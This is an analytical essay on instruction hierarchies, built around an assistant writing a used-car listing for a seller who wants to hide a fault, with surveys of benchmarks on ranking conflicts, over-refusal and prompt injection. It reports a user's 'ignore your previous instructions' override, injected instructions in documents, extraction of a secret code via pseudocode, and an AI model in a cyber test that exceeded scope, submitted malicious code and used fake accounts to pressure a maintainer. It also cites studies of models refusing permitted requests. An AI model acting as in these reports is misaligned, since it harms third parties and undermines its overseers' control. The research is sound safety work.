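An instruction hierarchy is much like a constraint hierarchy because in both, a stronger level takes priority over any number of weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues number individual instructions, with up to 12 levels in one prompt, and intend only the order of the numbers to count. An instruction ranked 82 should beat one ranked 61 just as it would beat one ranked 81. Levels in a constraint hierarchy work the same way, whereas with weights the size of the gap matters.

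An instruction hierarchy ranks each instruction by the authority of its speaker. Zhang and colleagues assign the levels in their tests at random, so an instruction to indent code by two spaces can take priority in one test and not in the next. That is reasonable for indentation, but an ethical ordering can't work this way, because hiding a fault doesn't become better when someone more senior asks for it. Even when a test involves honesty, the requirement to be honest comes from an instruction. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) includes requirements to report information accurately and completely, but it tests whether a model keeps to them when a lower-ranked source conflicts with them.

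Many conflicts are about authority. OpenAI gives the example of an AI assistant that sells cars. A user tells it to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1. The assistant should refuse because the dealer, not the customer, has the right to set the price, so it doesn't have to decide whether $1 would be fair.

Now suppose the seller writes the used-car listing by chatting with an assistant. The marketplace that runs the chat is the developer, or operator, and has asked for persuasive copy. The seller is the user and wants to leave out the fault. The buyer isn't part of the conversation. Here is what the ranking of speakers gives by itself, for this case and two variations:

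| Marketplace's instructions | User's instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| be persuasive | omit the fault | OL |
| be persuasive and disclose known faults | omit the fault | DL |
| be persuasive and never mention faults | disclose the fault | OL |

In the original case, the marketplace and the seller want compatible things, so an assistant that only ranks speakers would find no conflict and write OL, the worst listing in the ethical ordering. In the second case the marketplace protects the buyer, and in the third it overrules an honest seller. The buyer's interests are the same in all three cases, but such an assistant would consider them only if someone with enough authority mentioned them.

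Under the Model Spec, OpenAI is that someone for conduct that its root rules cover. Hiding worn brakes could lead to physical harm, and concealing a serious defect may be illegal, depending on where the car is sold and what the buyer was told. If a root rule applies, it works like the strict view's filter and leaves only DL and DP. DL then ranks higher because the marketplace wants persuasive copy. Hiding a scratch on the door would probably not involve any root rule.

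If neither a root rule nor a system rule covers the omission, the assistant should follow the user's instruction, though it may politely object first. OpenAI wants it to refuse only when the chain of command requires it. The assistant must not secretly warn the buyer, since that would make it an enforcer of morality.

The October 2025 version also forbids assistants that carry out tasks on their own, such as posting the listing and answering messages, from using deception unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorizes it. An instruction to close a sale, such as the one given to the models that sold the Ford truck, isn't explicit permission to mislead. But a seller who says "don't mention the leak" comes close to giving that permission, unless a higher rule makes the request inapplicable. The rule therefore protects buyers better when an assistant would deceive them on its own initiative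 than when a dishonest seller asks it to.

The 2026 values cover people in the buyer's position more fully. Newsroom America reports that minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Both values favour disclosure. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A buyer who can't see that the brakes are worn seems to need that protection. For smaller faults, the seller's instruction may well take priority.

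An assistant guided mainly by character would instead ask what an honest person would write in the listing on the seller's behalf. An honest person would mention a serious fault without needing a rule. The assistant's answer would depend less on whether the marketplace or the seller had asked for the omission. It would also be harder to predict for a scratch on the door, because honest people differ on whether to mention one.

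The chain of command ranks a few ethical rules above everything the user wants, as on the strict view, and ranks others below it. For instance, OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have a weak preference for kindness and the pursuit of truth, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A seller who just asks for "an ad for my car" should therefore get an honest one, but the assumption no longer holds once the seller asks for the fault to be left out. Rossi's proposal does the opposite and lets the user's wishes decide only what the moral order leaves open.

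A buyer's authority over an assistant can also depend on the setting. A buyer who chats with a dealer's sales assistant is a user, and the assistant has to honour their requests unless a higher level forbids it. A buyer who emails a question about an ad that another person's assistant wrote has no authority, because their message reaches the assistant as quoted text. Both buyers have as much to lose from a hidden oil leak.

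### Which instructions remain active

Once a model has found the instructions in a conversation, it has to determine which ones to follow. Kariyappa and Suh call these the active instructions, and describe them as the ones that no conflicting instruction of higher privilege overrides. Their formula is:

A = I \ {i ∈ I : some j ∈ I has higher privilege than i and conflicts with i}

Here I is the set of all instructions in the conversation, and the backslash means "without". The formula removes every instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one.

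This works for two instructions but not always for three. Consider these, in descending order of privilege:

1. Make no false statements about the car.
2. Describe every car as free of faults.
3. Mention the oil leak.

The first instruction conflicts with the second because this car has a fault, and the second conflicts with the third. The first and third are compatible, so the sensible response is to follow both. But the formula removes the third as well as the second, because j can be any instruction in the conversation, including one that has itself been overridden. An instruction to mislead the buyer, which the assistant must not follow, therefore cancels the user's request to be honest, and the assistant is free to say nothing about the leak.

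A constraint hierarchy keeps the first and third. With an error of 1 for each violation, the possible listings compare as follows:

| Listing | No false statements | Describe as free of faults | Mention the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the car faultless | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Says nothing about faults | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions the leak | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first listing loses at the top level. The other two tie at the second level because neither says the car has no faults. The third level selects the listing that mentions the leak.

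The formula is easy to repair. A program can start with the highest-ranked instruction and work downwards, removing an instruction only if it conflicts with a higher one that is still active. The detailed procedure in OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 amounts to this, since it drops an instruction that is misaligned with an *applicable* higher-level instruction. An earlier sentence in the same part of the Model Spec excludes any instruction that conflicts with a higher-authority one, without requiring the higher one to be applicable. Read literally, that sentence has the same flaw as the formula.

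Zhang and colleagues call an instruction active if it has the highest privilege in its conflict group. This definition is clear if all the instructions in a group exclude each other. In their coding tests, however, an average of six instructions are active although there are only four groups of style rules, so some groups must contain compatible instructions. Their prompt is more helpful for such groups, because in it they also tell the model to follow as many instructions as possible, which favours keeping the first and third instructions.

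The mistake in the formula doesn't affect Kariyappa and Suh's experiments, which use one known pair of conflicting instructions at a time. It would matter if someone used the formula to grade an assistant that receives instructions from many sources. A grader using it would accept a listing that omits the leak, even though the user asked for the leak to be mentioned and no valid instruction conflicted with that request.

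Even with the formula repaired, three instructions can be impossible to follow together although no two of them conflict. Suppose the website sets the short character limit, the marketplace wants sales talk, and the user wants to disclose the fault. The limit leaves room for the sales talk or the fault but not both, and without the limit a listing could include both. Because no pair conflicts, all three instructions remain active, but no listing can satisfy them all.

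To avoid this, the program has to check each instruction against all the active ones together, keeping it only if at least one outcome satisfies it and every instruction already kept. If each level contains a single yes/no instruction, this always selects the same outcomes as a constraint hierarchy. It takes more work than checking pairs, because finding an outcome that satisfies many constraints at once can be computationally hard, whereas twelve instructions have only 66 pairs.

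For the short listing, the corrected procedure gives a definite result, OL, because it keeps the limit and the sales talk and drops the user's request. This follows the ranking correctly, but it hides a fault that the seller wanted to disclose. Better logic makes an instruction hierarchy consistent, but whether the outcome is good depends on what the higher-ranked sources ask for. The result would be DP only if a rule about disclosure ranked above the marketplace's instructions.

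### What formal languages could add

The Model Spec ranks its levels but gives no general order among the root rules. When two root rules conflict, it instructs the model to do nothing. For a writing assistant this usually means declining a request, which is often fine, but it is riskier for an agent that has already acted. Suppose an agent may publish car listings but not withdraw them, and it learns after publishing one that the car's brakes are faulty. Withdrawing the listing would exceed the agreed scope of its task, which a root rule of October 2025 forbids without exception. Leaving it online could contribute to an accident. OpenAI wants an agent in this position to notify the user and ask for approval, but the user may not reply for days, and the listing would stay online in the meantime.

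A constraint hierarchy could rank the two rules. If preventing physical harm came first, the agent would withdraw the listing. But an agent that may exceed its authority whenever it expects to prevent harm could do so when it has misjudged the situation. OpenAI could reasonably put the limit on authority first, and the listing would then stay online until the user replied. Writing down the order would at least show that someone had considered the case and accepted the order's drawbacks. It might also lead to a better solution, such as giving the agent permission in advance to suspend any listing it has published.

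Formal languages can also represent partial compliance. Under the definitions of active instructions, a model must either follow an instruction or ignore it. If the marketplace requires at least 150 words and the user asks for 100, the model ignores the user's instruction, and a listing of 500 words is then as acceptable as one of 150. A constraint hierarchy that measures how far a listing is from the requested length selects 150 words, the permitted length closest to the user's request.

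A sensible model would probably do the same without any formula, and OpenAI's examples encourage it to. In one, a developer sets up a maths tutor that may give hints but not solutions. When a student demands a full solution, the tutor should offer to work through the problem together, step by step, which gives the student some of the help they wanted. In another, the assistant can't provide the full text of a book, so it offers a summary. Both are good second-best responses, but neither example shows how to rank two different ones.

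Conditional norms could help with this ranking, and the October 2025 version already contains some. For example, an assistant should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, but if it takes an irreversible one, it should try to limit the damage in advance, such as by making a backup. Cattown's rule about dogs and fences has the same structure. In a CP-net, reversibility is the parent feature, and the table for backups has one row for reversible actions and one for irreversible ones.

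Such tables are useful in practice because they show what is missing. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that several principles support at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Someone who fills in a table has to give an answer for every combination of conditions, including the difficult ones. A program can also check the tables for contradictions, such as the circle in Cattown's rules about cats and bells. But the author must choose the features beforehand, and users will still ask for things that no table mentions. Formal tables therefore suit a few recurring, high-stakes decisions better than they suit a whole Model Spec.

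An ethical ordering could also be used to judge what models do. McCauley and colleagues grade each response as a pass or a fail. Zhang and colleagues pass a response only if it satisfies every active instruction, so a model with an independent 95 percent chance of satisfying each of 13 instructions would pass about half the time. For the car listing, a pass/fail test of honesty counts OP and OL as equal failures. A developer using the ethical ordering could see that a new model that writes OP instead of OL has improved, though it still conceals the fault.

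A tester could compare a model with the reference for a larger listing by writing the model's preferences as a CP-net. If twenty yes/no features are independent, the tester needs only twenty comparisons, each between two listings that differ in one feature, instead of comparing all 550 billion pairs of listings. Further comparisons would show whether the features are independent, for example whether the model's preferred tone changes when a listing omits the fault.

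The tester should then compare the two nets table by table, because a single distance score could hide the one disagreement that matters, as it did for the seller whose preferences matched the ethical ones on everything except disclosure. The comparisons should come from listings the model writes as well as from its answers about which listing is better, because Kariyappa and Suh found cases in which a model correctly identified the prevailing instruction and then broke it in its response.

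## How well language models keep to a ranking

A program that solves a constraint hierarchy always follows its ranking, but a language model learns to follow one from examples, so researchers have to measure how often it does. Most of the 2026 experiments use conflicts of format, such as a business that wants answers only in English and a user who asks for French. Neither answer is ethically better, so the correct one depends only on whose instruction ranks higher, which makes it easy to see whether a model kept to the ranking. In a conflict of ethics, such as the seller's request to hide an oil leak, one outcome is also ethically worse than the other. Fewer experiments cover these conflicts, and results from format conflicts may not apply to them.

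### Whether the higher instruction wins

McCauley and colleagues measured how often 32 model configurations follow the higher-ranked instruction, using 2,323 conflicts and five attempts at each. In 499 of the conflicts, a user challenges the system message, where a business puts its standing instructions. In the other 1,824, the user's request is harmless, but a document the model reads, such as an email or web page, contains a separate instruction.

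On average, the models followed the system message over the user in 84.6 percent of cases, and the user's request over instructions in a document in 69.6 percent. When nothing conflicted, they succeeded in 96.6 and 98.3 percent of cases respectively, so most failures came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. Models differed widely. GPT-5.4 averaged 97.8 percent over both kinds of conflict, and Qwen 3 235B averaged 32.9 percent. The Qwen model resisted 5.4 percent of the instructions in documents, while Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them.

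How well models follow a rule depends partly on how forcefully it is worded, which makes no difference in a formal hierarchy. Adding an instruction to the system message to ignore attempts to override a rule raised compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 percent on the same requests. The presentation of the lower-ranked instruction also mattered. Models resisted 75.4 percent of the instructions that simply followed the text of a document, but only 64.0 percent when the added text also imitated the end of the document, acknowledged its content and told the model to pause its task.

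Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested whether the system message carries any authority. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format that programs can read) or in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. Given only one of the instructions, each of the eight models followed it at least 94 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10 to 96 percent.

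For comparison, the researchers put both instructions into the user's message and recorded how often the model followed the first one. If the system message carries authority, moving that instruction there should make the model follow it more often:

| Model | Change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 points |
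| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 points |
| two Llama models | −26 and −29 points |

Three models follow the hierarchy to some extent, two ignore it and three reverse it. Gemma-3-27B has no separate place for a system message and joins it to the user's text, which probably explains the lack of an effect. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10 percent of conflicts, so it ranks the user first fairly consistently. A developer could predict its behavior more easily than that of a model that follows each side half the time. All eight are fairly small models that anyone can download, and some date from 2024. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect grew with model size.

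A ranking cannot settle a conflict between instructions of equal authority, but a model may still lean to one side. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studies such conflicts, including some about values, political views or styles of communication. The paper warns that a change of wording can alter how a model visibly settles the conflict without removing the lean, so an assistant that seems to balance two requests may still favour one of them.

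### Whether only the order matters

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models respond only to the order of the numbers that mark each instruction's priority. They changed the numbers by up to 3 but kept their order, which would not affect the results of a formal hierarchy. For six models, between 3.7 and 17.1 percent of coding tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The lowest figure is for a small Qwen model that fails nearly every task anyway.

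Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs. The numbers on the style rules shouldn't affect whether a program works, so changes in that result give a rough idea of how much variation to expect. For GPT-5.4, whether the program worked changed in 3.0 percent of tasks, while compliance with the style rules changed in 16.9 percent, so most of the changes in compliance for this model seem to come from the new numbers. Average accuracy moved by less than five points for every model, so the new numbers mainly changed which tasks a model failed.

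The notation also affects how well models keep to a ranking. Zhang and colleagues wrote the same priorities both as ranks, where 1 is the highest priority, and as scores, where the largest number is the highest priority. Switching from ranks to scores lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the coding tasks by about eight points each. The models' order relative to each other was much more stable. Only two of the 45 pairs among ten models changed places, a Kendall tau distance of 2.

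Language models also make more errors when a ranking has more levels, whereas a constraint solver may take longer but doesn't become less accurate. Zhang and colleagues kept constant the number of rules a program had to satisfy, and went from six levels without conflicts to twelve levels with up to eleven conflicts. Accuracy fell by between 6.8 and 24.1 points, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, passed 42.7 percent of the full set of 853 tasks.

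That figure makes performance look worse than it is, because a single broken rule fails the whole task. GPT-5.4 passed 60.9 percent of the coding tasks when it reasoned at length before answering, and 15.5 percent without reasoning. Each task has six style rules, so a 60.9 percent pass rate corresponds to following each rule about 92 percent of the time, if the code always works and the rules are independent. These percentages are probably out of date because stronger models have since appeared, but researchers can repeat the test with shifted numbers on any model.

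### Where the process breaks down

Kariyappa and Suh divide the task into three steps: identifying the relevant instructions, working out which of them prevail, and writing a response that follows them. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed, so they had an evaluator model read the reasoning that models wrote before answering and identify the step where each failure began. They note that written reasoning is useful evidence but not a perfect record of what a model computes.

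One study tested three models on 541 conflicts about format and 1,860 about protected information, such as a password that the model must not reveal. Zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges separated the system message from the conflicting request. Violations generally became more common as the conversation grew, whereas a constraint in a formal hierarchy keeps the same priority however long the conversation is.

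The clearest case comes from a separate experiment in which the system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and a user later asked for the previous answer in French. The model stayed in English 61.7 percent of the time after one unrelated exchange and never after eight. Yet it was almost always right when asked directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, so the rule was still available to it even when it answered in French.

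Different models fail at different steps. With format rules, Qwen3.6-35B mostly misjudged which instruction took priority when the two instructions were close together, and mostly overlooked the rule when they were far apart. With protected information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly at the last step. In one example of this, a system message contains a secret access code and an instruction not to include it in a response. The user asks for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning includes the rule that the code must not appear, but the pseudocode it then writes contains the code.

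Since models recognize conflicts better than they resolve them, Kariyappa and Suh had each model check its own work. In one version, a second copy of the model looks for conflicts in the input while the first copy writes. In another, the model reviews its draft and rewrites it if it finds a violation. Reviewing drafts reduced violations of format rules by 81 to 99 percent in three models but increased typical response times by 48 percent. Reviewing also makes the model work more like a constraint solver, which checks complete outcomes against the constraints.

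The checks were weaker against an attacker that revised its request after each failure. For GPT-5.3, checking the input prevented 45 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and reviewing drafts prevented 30 percent. The input check often detected the attack, but the model complied anyway.

### Reading the winner from inside the model

A model that breaks a ranking might still represent it internally. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that usually follows the user's instruction. They trained probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from a model's internal activity. Using the activity just before the model began its answer, the best probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with an accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier given only the two conflicting instructions, their wording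 and which one was in the system message reached 0.80. The researchers found similar signals in two other models.

This is weaker evidence for an internal ranking than it may seem. The probe detects the result of the conflict, and any model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must differ internally between the two cases, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge. An internal ranking would be more general, such as a signal for "the system message outranks the user" that stays the same whatever the instructions are about.

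The researchers also tried to change the result with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activity while it writes. The share of coherent answers that followed the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. They tested only four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". The pattern was the average of four probes trained on these same conflicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work on the other 37. Each conflict has two arrangements, depending on which instruction is in the system message. Steering had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements.

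Another pattern separated the two kinds of case better but raised compliance only to 0.156. Therefore, a pattern that predicts a decision well may not be able to change it. The researchers leave open whether any of this applies to conflicts about safety.

### Training on five levels

In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained the same Llama model on a ranking with five levels. From the top, these are the platform's rules, the developer's instructions, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and documents or results from tools. The researchers tested all ten pairs of levels.

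They used preference training, in which a model receives two answers to the same prompt and learns to make the better one more likely. Here the better answer follows the higher-ranked instruction. In the most successful version, the model has to prefer it by a margin that depends on the levels:

margin = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

The levels run from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom. Here i is the level that should take priority, and j is the level that conflicts with it. The margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 if a document conflicts with the platform's rules, but 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 if it conflicts with the user's message. The training treats some violations as worse than others, much as an ethical ordering does.

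Before training, the model followed the higher level in 24.5 percent of the conflicts, averaged over the ten pairs, and after training it did so in 83.8 percent. Much of that gain comes from learning the notation. The prompts marked each level with symbols the model had never seen, and without training it gave no answer in about half the conflicts. When Bolliger and Jäger presented the same conflicts as ordinary text, the untrained model got 66.0 percent right and the trained one 79.3 percent. The improvement in settling conflicts is therefore probably closer to 13 percentage points than to 59.

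The trained model also doesn't treat its levels as a strict order would. In a lexicographic order, the top level beats the one just below it as decisively as it beats the last. The trained model's reliability depended on how far apart the levels were:

| Distance between the levels | Higher level won, untrained | Higher level won, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 71.9% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 88.1% |
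| 3 | 31.1% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 97.5% |

Larger margins for distant levels may contribute to this pattern, but they can't be the whole cause, because the untrained model and a version trained without margins show it too. An important rule gets the least protection when a developer puts it only one level above the instructions that conflict with it.

A model can also appear obedient by refusing everything, so the test also included harmless requests that resembled conflicts. The trained model refused 5.7 percent of these, and the version without margins refused 12.0 percent. A version trained with a simpler margin and without the component that marks each word's level refused 57.6 percent. These figures come from one small model, with each version trained once.

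Training a model to follow its instructions more reliably doesn't improve the instructions. Bolliger and Jäger warn that an organization could use their method to put its commercial interests above its users' interests, for example by keeping the model from acknowledging a product's flaws.

### When ethics favours one side

None of these results shows whether a model puts ethics above what a user wants. The 41 conflicts of Balp-Straffon and colleagues are about format, wording and style. Zhang and colleagues use instructions about coding style and other matters, and rank them at random. McCauley and colleagues chose mostly requests that are harmless in themselves, to separate obedience to the ranking from general safety. The conflicts that Kariyappa and Suh call safety conflicts are about protecting secrets. Bolliger and Jäger include the platform's rules, but their score records only whether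 the higher level wins.

In one part of McCauley and colleagues' test, which resembles the car listing, the system message requires the model to report certain details from a record and the user wants them left out. Models kept the details in 68.7 percent of these conflicts, whereas they obeyed a rule against disparaging a brand in 96.4 percent. So even when a marketplace does require disclosure, a seller who asks the model to omit something may have a fair chance of succeeding.

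The sales scenarios of Zaman and colleagues test ethics directly, and in them a product's defects affected dishonesty more than the instructions did. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. It uses fifteen Russian professional codes of ethics and has 3,433 generated requests, each of which conflicts with a particular clause. For example, a school psychologist asks for a letter to parents that summarizes an assessment. The request doesn't look dangerous, but the letter would breach the psychologist's code. Each request is paired with a legitimate one that has the same setting and people, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

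Of the fourteen combinations of model and reasoning mode tested, eleven produced text that broke the clause in response to most of the requests, usually without a warning. When a model did give a warning, it still supplied the forbidden text nearly three times out of four. The models that did better declined more of the improper requests and still helped with the matching legitimate ones.

A language model also did the grading, so the researchers checked whether its judgments depended on the clause or on its own standard of safety. When they replaced the clause with one from another profession's code, 91.3 percent of the violations it had found disappeared. Specialists who labelled a sample of the results largely agreed with the model's grades.

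Weaker models obeyed prohibitions twice as often as obligations. This may be because a forbidden statement appears in the draft, which makes it easier to detect than an omission. The difference matters for the car listing, where "don't describe a faulty car as faultless" is a prohibition and "disclose the fault" is an obligation.

These results don't show that the models ranked the user above the code, because a model may not have known the clause or noticed that it applied. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Of the three models that Anichkov and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, two obeyed the codes less often with it. GPT-5.4, however, improved greatly with more reasoning on the coding tasks, where the prompt states every rule and its rank.

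Models also make the opposite mistake. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tests models from seven families on requests for help in getting round rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined 75 percent of the time, even when the request had no harmful use and the model discussed what was wrong with the rule. This is a drawback of treating every rule as if it belonged at the top of the ranking. On the view that ethics can sometimes give way, such a rule should be among the first to do so, while on the strict view it was never a requirement of ethics.

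Models help a psychologist breach a code but won't help someone get round an absurd rule. I suspect they respond to how a request looks. A request to evade a rule makes it obvious that a rule is at stake, while the psychologist's request looks like routine office work. The two studies used different requests, so this is only a guess. A direct test would take one rule and vary whether it is just and whether the request mentions it.

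### Refusing more or judging better

Developers often respond to such failures by writing a clearer system prompt (another name for the system message). If the model then refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at telling permitted requests from forbidden ones, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates these explanations with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty.

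The method uses two rates. The hit rate H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, with 0 for a rate of one half. Two measures follow:

- discriminability = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Higher discriminability means the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower criterion means it refuses more readily. In terms of an ethical ordering, discriminability depends on how well the model orders requests from safe to unsafe, and the criterion is the point in that order where it divides permitted requests from forbidden ones.

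The researchers tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, including one that told the model to follow the system and developer over the user and tools. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity, from a vague priority to explicit conditions with a default for doubtful cases:

| Clarity | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 |
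| Explicit, with a default | 2.41 | 0.363 |

The criterion fell steadily, while the small differences in discriminability were not statistically significant. For a model with these average values, going from the vague prompt to the clearest one would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 75 to 80 percent, and refusals of safe ones from about 4.6 to 5.8 percent. Many developers would accept that trade-off. But the clearer prompt makes the model refuse more often without making it better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A developer who wants fewer mistakes of both kinds needs a better model, and discriminability did differ greatly between models.

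The instruction to follow the hierarchy raised the share of responses that visibly deferred to a higher-ranked instruction from 1.3 percent under the other prompts to 9.1 percent. The model that sorted the responses was not shown the original requests, so Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that a response may announce that it follows the ranking without handling the conflict correctly. The evidence is also limited for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 of the requests in this analysis, whereas the ten smaller models received 850.

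### Calling an action harmful and taking it anyway

A model's good judgement is useful only if it guides what the model does. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

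In this case, ethics conflicted with the task's reward for finding the data, not with an instruction. The person who stood to lose, like the buyer of the car, was not part of the conversation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other providers gave similar results.

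The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. If this was a sincere mistake, the failure would be one of identification. Its answers to the direct question make that explanation less convincing, although they don't prove that it was aware of the harm while it was attacking. In the secret access code example, by contrast, the correct judgement and the violation occurred in the same response.

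This difference affects which fixes could work. Kariyappa and Suh's checks rely on a model's answer to a direct question, and they help only if that answer then determines what the model does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation isn't real.
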